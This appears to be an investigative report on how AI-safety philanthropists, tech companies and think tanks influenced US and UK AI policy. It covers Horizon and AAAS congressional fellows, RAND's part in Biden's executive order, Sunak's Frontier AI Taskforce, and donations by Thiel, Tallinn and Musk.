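The House and Senate differ most on disclosure. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. The report must name the source and amount of the pay, and the office must update it every quarter. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* also requires fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House has no similar rule on pay, as the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, noted in *Insidious and totally legal way that industry has infiltrated Congress*.

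Both chambers restrict what fellows may work on. The House ethics manual bars duties that would bring the sponsor any "direct or indirect benefit", apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. The Senate bars work on "issues related to the interest of the individual company or industry" funding the fellow, according to POGO's *Congress still fails to enforce ethics rules for fellows*.

Enforcement is weak. POGO reviewed the Senate forms on file in April 2016 and found that some senators had employed fellows without filing the paperwork. It had no House records to check.

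### The older programmes and the companies' money

Congress took in experts paid by outside groups long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, has placed scientists there for decades. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices and committees, lists 123 fellows over ten years in its *Meet the Fellows*. The Examiner counted 15 congressional placements for Horizon.

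TechCongress also covers a wider range of subjects. Its 2026 group of 15, introduced in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, includes specialists in defence technology, data science and climate resilience, who advise on subjects including data privacy, energy and AI. Their preparation is much like Horizon's but shorter. The first week of orientation introduces Capitol Hill, and the second covers the specific jobs that fellows do for their offices.

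In September 2023, a month before Bordelon's investigation, several Senate offices took on AI fellows through AAAS. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note from the law firm Akin Gump, lists six scientists on year-long terms with Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds and with the Senate Banking Committee. The six had worked at universities, federal agencies and tech companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google.

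That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were supporting AI fellows in Congress through AAAS. This story deserves at least as much attention as the October one, because the donors themselves would have to obey whatever Congress passed. Their interest was direct and didn't have to be traced through a foundation or a social circle.

Heinrich and Rounds are among both the senators who had AAAS fellows and those who had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Each may have had two outside-paid AI advisers, or the same people may have been counted twice because the programmes overlapped. Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, its older counterparts, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile on a site that tracks grants. The grants make it harder to divide Washington's AI fellows into those funded by a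 billionaire and those funded by industry, though they don't prove that Horizon helped to pay for those six scientists.

### Disclosure, donor control and conflicts of interest

Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. That is too strong for Horizon, which publishes profiles of its fellows, two of which the Examiner used. The official paperwork is less informative. A Senate supervisor reporting the source of a fellow's pay would naturally write "Horizon" or "AAAS", and a reader would have to look further to find the link to Moskovitz or Google, respectively. A House office needn't report the pay at all. Both programmes' funding is about equally hard to trace through this paperwork, mostly because of Congress's rules.

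Neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner reports a case in which Open Philanthropy chose a fellow or told one what to write. The Examiner shows that the people involved knew each other. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Jason Matheny, who later ran the RAND Corporation and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. People with a shared background can pick applicants who think like them without asking about ideology, so Horizon's selection could be biased even if, as it says, it doesn't screen for views. That is a reason for suspicion, but a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would be much better evidence.

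AAAS is an old scientific society with many members and purposes of its own. A company that pays for a few of its fellows has little influence over it, and it would carry on if Google stopped paying. Horizon was more vulnerable to a funder's influence because it was new and owed its start to one funder, Open Philanthropy. It might not have survived if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it in 2023.

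The conflict-of-interest test gives the opposite result. The Senate rule bars fellows from working on issues that concern the company or industry funding them. Google and Microsoft sell AI, and these fellows were there to advise on AI, so it is hard to think of a clearer case. The obvious defence is that the companies only support AAAS, which provides the fellowship, but accepting that defence would let any company get round the rule by giving through a charity.

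Horizon says it takes no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs. The Senate's wording seems not to cover a foundation with strong opinions about AI, because a foundation is not a "company or industry". The rule also does not cover the private holdings of a donor's donor, such as Moskovitz's investments, though someone could argue that it should.

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, would probably not accept this distinction. Speaking about Horizon, he told reporters that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws for their field, and he called that a conflict of interest. His description fits the company-supported fellows better, although Blumenthal's hire from OpenAI shows why he used it. POGO had criticized industry-paid fellows for years, so it was not singling out AI safety.

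### Did any fellow change a bill?

Politico established where the fellows worked. To show that they also changed policy, a reporter would need evidence such as drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow's edits, emails, or an account from a colleague who was in the room. Comparing the office with similar ones that had no fellow would also help.

The Examiner, which claimed in its headline that Horizon's fellows "secured influence", came closest to a specific case. It relied on three examples, all about export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. One fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and her Horizon profile credits her with "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist, studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government.

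In the third example, a Horizon fellow worked in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about dealings between the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Then, in August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top-end chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the Act, but Banks's office did not respond.

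The silence proves nothing either way. Banks had other reasons to support such a bill. As the Examiner itself pointed out, national security hawks tend to favour export controls whatever they think of effective altruism. The order of events is also hard to interpret, because a senator who already meant to be tough on China and chips might have picked that fellow for that reason.

Blumenthal's case has the same weakness. One of his staff had come from OpenAI on a fellowship, and he was working with Senator Josh Hawley on a plan to license advanced AI, an idea that Raji thought Open Philanthropy was pushing. But senators could hear from AI companies without a fellow's help. Weeks earlier, the Senate had begun its listening sessions with the companies' chief executives, several of whom said they supported regulation.

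Some evidence also suggests that the fellows don't act as a bloc. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of both. This testimony is weaker evidence because the source was anonymous and friendly to Horizon. But some fellows have also published essays, which anyone can check, against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

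The fellows probably had some influence, good or bad, since dozens of capable specialists each spent a year in offices short of expertise. Horizon promotes the programme on the difference that fellows make, so a finding that they had no influence would embarrass it more than its critics. But nobody has identified a decision that went the donors' way because a fellow was there and would have gone differently with another competent adviser in the job.

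The measures that supporters publish don't settle this either. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a write-up for donors, said that every fellow who had finished the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service. That figure doesn't measure how much influence they had. It does mean that some people Horizon chose will have ten or twenty years to become influential, which may matter more than anything they did as fellows.

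Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon's entire spending in 2023 was about $4.2 million, or 6% as much, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. This comparison somewhat understates Horizon's access, because its fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

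### Horizon in 2026

Horizon's programme has continued after the bad press and a change of administration, and by July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni. Its listed past hosts include the departments of Commerce and State, the military research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. A notice at Rutgers also lists the White House and the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War.

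The 2027 call is also the first with a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years of full-time experience, who may lead teams and advise top officials. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a separate program, for which Horizon began recruiting in summer 2026. It sends people with relevant experience to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Pay runs from $170,000 to over $200,000, and starts at $250,000 for senior fellows. Horizon prefers candidates who hold or have held a security clearance. The old description of a fellowship as mainly an education for the fellow fits people this experienced poorly, but it comes from Congress's rules, and these fellows go to agencies.

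Horizon's Career Accelerator helps people who aren't ready for a placement or don't want one. According to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it may suit a student who needs a few months of internship funding, or a professional who needs money and contacts for the 3 to 12 months it takes to move into AI policy.

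Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest funder was Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with a single grant of $11.8 million in 2023. That is nearly three times the $4.35 million that Cause IQ gives as Horizon's revenue for the year, perhaps because Horizon had recorded some of the grant as revenue earlier, when Good Ventures promised the money.

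The next largest donors are the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, which hide the donors behind that $14 million. Good Ventures accounts for 39% of the total. If Moskovitz and Tuna were also behind all of the money from the two sponsors, their share would be 86%. The public filings therefore don't show whether Horizon's phrase "many donors" is a fair description of its finances or a generous one.

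## What did reporters find about think tanks and government AI policy?

In December 2023, two months after his story on the fellows, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the RAND Corporation had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government for 75 years. It runs three research centres for the Defense Department and one for Homeland Security. Politico's headline called RAND a "think tank tied to tech billionaires".

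The main tie was to Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND $16 million for this kind of work in 2023. RAND received $5.5 million in April, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), and $10.5 million in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive, could spend both gifts as he chose. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy, a research fund meant to inform policymakers, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

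Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny himself more than any project, and said his past work had impressed it. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and founded a think tank at Georgetown University. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

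### The order's reporting rule

Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the text on GovInfo used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report any training or planned training of very powerful models. Companies had to describe their plans and security, say who held the finished model, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

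The rule initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

RAND staff had proposed much of this in public. Matheny presented the proposals to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and to the House Science Committee in June (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, gave the Senate a longer list of proposals in September (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023).

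| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | The order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | Not specified | Not specified | Defense Production Act |
| Training runs | Report above 10²⁷ bit operations | Report above 10²⁶ operations | Security rules above 10²⁶ operations | Report above 10²⁶ operations |
| Computing clusters | Report above 1,000 AI chips | Report above 1,000 AI chips | Report above 10,000 advanced chips | Report above 10²⁰ operations per second |
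| Testing | Research into better tests | Tests before release | Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Companies report their own test results |

The April threshold of 10²⁷ bit operations is lower than the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations. By that conversion, the April threshold equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations.

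The legal power and the threshold for training runs are close matches, and it is unlikely that the White House arrived at both without RAND. The rest of the order was milder than what RAND wanted. Owners had to report a cluster only if it had the power of something like 100,000 leading 2023 AI chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Alstott also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, while the order proposed such checks only for foreign customers. Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any existing system had used, so the general threshold would not have applied to any model already on the market.

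### How much of it did RAND write?

The fullest account of RAND's role outside Politico is in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter is hostile and sometimes wrong. For example, it calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, when the money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife. But it has footnotes, so readers can see which claims come from Politico.

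According to the letter, Politico reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were most involved in section 4. One of them was a senior information scientist, which was Alstott's job title. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts may not differ much, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft.

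Cruz added that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered most of the same subjects, but its reporting rule doesn't provide for independent assessment or the power to hold back an unsafe model. Alstott also wanted the government to require screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences, but the order told officials to encourage screening and make it a condition of federal research funding.

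The sharpest criticism came from an unnamed AI researcher, who told Politico that RAND had moved from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions". Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, repeats the criticism. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that its job was to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

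Hiday's answer is reasonable, because governments go to think tanks for this, but it doesn't address disclosure. RAND says it discloses who pays for its published research, but testimony is not a research publication, according to a footnote in each of the three testimonies. None of the three names Open Philanthropy. Matheny's written statement to senators in April did not disclose that a foundation with strong views on AI was giving him $5.5 million that month.

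The evidence for Politico's chain from grant to policy is uneven:

- Open Philanthropy's own records document the link from the grants to Matheny.
- RAND's statements document that it made recommendations for the order. Politico's reporting is the evidence that it supplied long drafts.
- The link from those recommendations to the reporting rule is an inference, though the matching details make it a strong one.
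- It is also an inference that RAND would have recommended something else without the money, and this one is weak.

Matheny was already warning senators about AI in early March 2023, the month before the first gift. In a written statement, he listed disinformation and the design of biological weapons among the threats (Matheny, 2023). The October gift came too late to pay for proposals he had made in April and June, although he may have known it was coming. Matheny and Alstott had also both recently worked on technology policy at the White House, which gave it an obvious reason to call RAND regardless of any grants.

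### The Georgetown think tank

Matheny may have held his views before the RAND grants, but he was also already connected with Open Philanthropy by then. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank he founded at Georgetown. That was almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

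Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. According to paperwork the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the federal government repaid it monthly. So taxpayers paid Buchanan while he was in government, whereas Horizon pays its own fellows.

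Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Examiner stressed that Anthropic supported these limits and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021. But the support it cites is a letter Anthropic sent to the Trump administration in 2025, years after Buchanan began this work, so it doesn't show that Anthropic helped make the policy. Buchanan told the paper that he had strictly followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he answered only to Biden and senior aides.

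The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, but said that funding like-minded people could still give rich donors' preferences more weight in policy. CSET is probably a better example of this than RAND, which was rich and well known long before Open Philanthropy gave it money. CSET could hardly have existed at its size without Open Philanthropy. CSET gave people who worried about AI and China several years to become experts, and two of them then went to work for the president.

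### The letter to NIST and the end of the order

Biden's order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write guidance for red-team tests. Companies then had to report how their models did on those tests. Anyone who helped NIST with the guidance could therefore affect what companies had to report.

On 14 December 2023, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director about the agency's new AI Safety Institute, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted to know how the institute would award research money and who would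 oversee it. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND, whose research might influence NIST's work.

The lawmakers' letter is dated a day before Politico published its story about RAND and the order, so they were not reacting to that story. Not all of them opposed government testing of AI. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, has since announced a bill to make the institute's successor permanent, according to MeriTalk.

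Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration said the order had put "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The order's reporting rule, which Open Philanthropy's funding may have influenced, lasted less than 15 months.

Trump then moved partway back toward Biden's policy. In June 2026 he signed an order that asks AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also sets up classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, though the new reviews are voluntary and mostly about cybersecurity. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing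 many Biden-era* (2026) had called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette" a month before the signing.

Trump's officials had campaigned against what they saw as excessive AI safety rules, so this is some evidence that powerful models push governments towards testing, regardless of who advises them. It isn't conclusive, because the donors were still active in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave Matheny another $2.5 million to spend at his discretion in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

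### Rishi Sunak's taskforce

The British reporting focused more on appointments than on policy drafts. Laurie Clarke wrote in Politico Europe in 2023 that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against corporate control of AI, cites the article in arguing that talk of existential risk has often drawn policymakers away from present harms.

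Much of the attention was on the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that Sunak set up to study the most advanced models. It also helped to prepare the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In October, The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, published a list of its members' connections, and a version appeared as Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). They reported on four people:

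| Person | Role | Ties to safety funders | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's joint representative for the summit | None reported | DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce member | $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy to his institute, Mila | $10 million from Google to Mila since 2016; co-founded a company later sold to ServiceNow |
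| David Krueger | Expert researcher | About $2.3 million from several funders, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | Expert researcher | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy; safety funders supported his Alignment Research Center | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |

The Citizens blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism" for the summit's focus on distant dangers. Combining the two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Clifford's reported ties were to DeepMind's founders and to government, since he chaired ARIA, a state research agency devised by Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings. Those ties suggest that companies and political insiders had influence, but are little evidence that Moskovitz or the other donors did. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to his own website, but a job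 he took later is poor evidence about the advice he gave in 2023.

Krueger is the clearest case of a researcher funded by donors. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally" received the $2.3 million, which may be misleading because large grants to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computing. The Citizens, in its own list, says only that he received funding.

Christiano's links were more complicated. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center, which was also one of the Taskforce's partners, so the government was working with an organisation that one of its own researchers, Christiano, had founded. That would raise a conflict of interest whoever funded the organisation, and it is the most concrete problem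 the two outlets found.

The government said little about how it would handle conflicts of interest on the Taskforce. In a press release of 18 October, it said the Taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, and his department were responsible for identifying and dealing with any conflict between his interests and his public duties. The Citizens asked whether the same applied to everyone else. In its first progress report, the Taskforce had already promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. But the department didn't reply when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

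In the progress report, the UK government also explained why it was hiring outsiders. It quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right, and said this had to change. In 2023, few people had worked on dangers from the most advanced models, and safety funders had paid for much of that work, so a government could end up with Open Philanthropy's grantees simply by looking for specialists.

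### From the appointments to British policy

The grants and appointments are on record, but the evidence that they influenced policy is much weaker than in the American case. Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times presented a memo or draft by any of the four that Sunak's government adopted. They inferred the influence from who was involved and what the summit was about.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that in October 2023 Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". But Krueger and Christiano joined his taskforce after he had decided to create it, so their work there could have shaped its research but can't have given him the idea.

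Sunak had other reasons to be interested. The Record wrote that Downing Street launched the Taskforce after ChatGPT's release attracted attention. Policymakers were close to panic when he announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

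Sunak also seems to have been curious himself. A Time story carried by Magzter, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, describes his meeting in Downing Street with the heads of three AI companies. After polite talk about economic opportunities, he surprised them by asking about the risks and why they had signed such a worrying declaration. Hassabis separately briefed him that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to the New Statesman (2026).

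The evidence of access is therefore stronger for the companies than for the donors, since the executives spoke to the prime minister about this very subject. Parliament also heard warnings about the companies at a House of Lords hearing in September, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Hogarth said AI was underhyped and described a race between companies and countries to build very powerful systems. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, was speaking for himself at the same hearing. He said that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed, and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

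Spiked (2023), an opinion magazine, went much further than the reporters and said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It said that their small subcultures would have stayed obscure without money from billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The claim about money may be partly right. ChatGPT's release can explain why governments on both sides of the Atlantic suddenly wanted an AI policy in 2023, but not why they concentrated on huge training runs and catastrophic misuse rather than starting with biased hiring software or copyright. The donors had spent years paying people to work on training runs and misuse, and those people had proposals ready when ministers asked.

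## What did each of the five men pay for?

Money from all five men seems to have reached one small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky now argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, so if billionaires are funding fear of AI, we would expect them to have given to MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists donors who have given at least $5,000 and wanted to be named.

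| Name on the list | Link to the five | Total | Gave in the past five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $15,925,143 | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn gives on its recommendations | $3,372,000 | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Himself | $1,631,447 | Yes |
| Thiel Foundation | Thiel's foundation | $1,627,000 | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably includes some of Musk's money | $412,252 | Yes |
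| Alameda Research | Bankman-Fried's trading firm | $132,226 | No |

The totals for recent supporters include matching money their gifts brought in, so they may be a little too high. Musk is not on the list, but a research programme he paid for in 2015 supported a project at MIRI.

None of the five seems to be MIRI's largest donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum as its largest donor, ahead of Open Philanthropy. In May 2021 MIRI announced an anonymous gift worth $15.6 million, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The gift, which may have come from the same investor, is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy has given MIRI in total.

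MIRI's list covers only gifts. Some of the five have also bought shares in AI companies and made pledges, which count as spending only once they are paid. The New York Times's figure of $530 million for Bankman-Fried combined gifts, share purchases and pledges.

### Peter Thiel

Thiel started earliest and, as far as the records show, gave the least. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched other people's donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and the institute raised the full amount. He joined its board of advisers before the drive ended. That May the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at Stanford. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a passage from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* that credits the summit to Thiel, Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The summit ran every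 year until 2012.

At the time, the institute itself planned to build a superintelligent machine. On its tax returns up to 2006, it said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It knew about the danger, since Yudkowsky had concluded by about 2003 that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality. But Thiel was backing people who hoped to build the machine and make it safe, not a campaign to prevent it from being built.

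In the winter of 2013 he again matched donations, mostly one for one. According to MIRI's announcement, he matched gifts of $5,000 or more from new donors three for one, so a new donor's $5,000 cost him $15,000. A year later he pledged $150,000 outright and another $100,000 if other people gave as much. MIRI (2014) reports that 83 donors met that condition. The offers of 2006 and 2014 come to $350,000, about a fifth of his total. MIRI's list doesn't date the rest, but according to Timelines his funding ended in 2015.

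Thiel explained why he changed his mind in a talk at the Oxford Union, part of which appears in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He said that by 2015 the institute no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before and had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which called humanity's survival "unattainable", confirmed that the institute's people had become Luddites.

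Thiel's dates roughly fit MIRI's history. In April 2013 the institute announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on safe AI. But Thiel made his $250,000 offer 20 months later, so the new plan can't have put him off immediately. By 2023 he was also telling the story with hindsight.

He has since become an open enemy of the field. In lectures in September 2025, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. Reason (2025) quotes him calling both of them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Fortune (2026) reported that the idea was still central to his thinking in July 2026.

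Thiel may have got more out of the relationship than the $1.6 million he put in, because an introduction to the right start-up can easily be worth more than that. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky shaped Thiel's early AI investments and helped to connect him with DeepMind.

AI was only one of Thiel's interests. The forum post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* says that he paid for anti-ageing research and for seasteading, the attempt to found settlements at sea, and that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013. Its author believed he had not been active around that community for about a decade. Any story that lists him among AI safety's current backers is badly out of date.

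### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's personal donations to MIRI total only $4,447 more than Thiel's, but unlike Thiel, he kept giving. He began in December 2010, when he and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000. He cites MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk, so in his case the grantee influenced the donor.

Much of Tallinn's later giving has followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs a process for choosing grants that he and other donors then pay for. In the first half of 2020, this process led to $340,000 in grants to MIRI: $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb and $20,000 (6%) from the fund itself, so a reporter who checked only the fund's own grants would have missed most of the money.

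Tallinn gave MIRI another $543,000 in the second half of 2020. His two gifts that year make up half of what he has given MIRI in his own name. If all the money that MIRI lists under the fund's name was also his, he has given MIRI about $5 million in total.

He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

MIRI has probably received a small share of his giving. Longterm Wiki puts his lifetime donations above $150 million, including more than $51 million in 2024, and estimates that about 86% goes to AI safety. The site is machine-written, so its figures are only a starting point for someone with access to the filings.

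According to the same site, Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, the company's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. That is the total for the round, so counting it as Tallinn's own investment or adding it to his donations would be a mistake.

### Elon Musk's research programme

In January 2015, after a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, Musk announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), whose advisers included Musk, said most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

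The institute invited applications for the first $6 million, and 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied won grants. Musk had specified that $2 million should go out in each of three years. This turned out to be awkward because a one-year project could use only first-year money. If too many teams proposed short projects, the institute would use up its first $2 million and have to turn good teams away while $4 million was reserved for later years.

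Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, mainly to pay for strong proposals that $6 million would not cover. It also persuaded several teams to spread their work over a longer period. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the combined total at about $7 million.

The winners studied a wider range of subjects than the press accounts of doomsday money would suggest:

- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions to people.
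- Michael Webb at Stanford studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial.
- Heather Roff looked at how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".
- Benja Fallenstein at MIRI worked on aligning superintelligent systems with human values.
- Teams at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Paul Christiano, who later joined Rishi Sunak's taskforce, led one of the projects on learning human values.

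The first three could have come from people who work on AI ethics. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Tegmark even complained that the Terminator story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Most of the grants were small. The average was a little over $190,000, and the institute had told finalists they would have a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. One of the larger awards, £1 million, went to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to ask for small grants had deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, was under-represented among the winners.

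The institute planned to spend Musk's other $4 million later, on whichever areas looked most promising. In 2021 the Musk Foundation sent the institute $4 million, according to Fortune (2022). That may have been a new gift or the rest of the old one, so adding it to the $10 million could count the same money twice. It was also small compared with the $5.7 billion Musk gave to charity that year. Fortune saw few obvious signs that effective altruism had affected his giving, although Igor Kurganov, a poker player active in the movement, had been the main contact at the foundation for several grantees.

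The Future of Life Institute no longer needs Musk's money. In 2025 it gave other charities $26.7 million, more than two and a half times the size of his whole programme. It now refuses donations from AI companies and names Musk's SpaceXAI among them.

### Musk and OpenAI

Musk gave several times more to OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015. The usual figure is $38 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes him as "investing" this sum, but it was a charitable donation. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the total at about $44 million, paid between 2015 and 2017.

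Accounts also differ on when Musk stopped donating. OpenAI argued that his direct donations ended in 2017, according to the Daily Journal. But Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* dates his last contribution to four years before his 2024 lawsuit, which would be 2020. Some reporters may have included his non-cash contributions, which the two sides also argued about.

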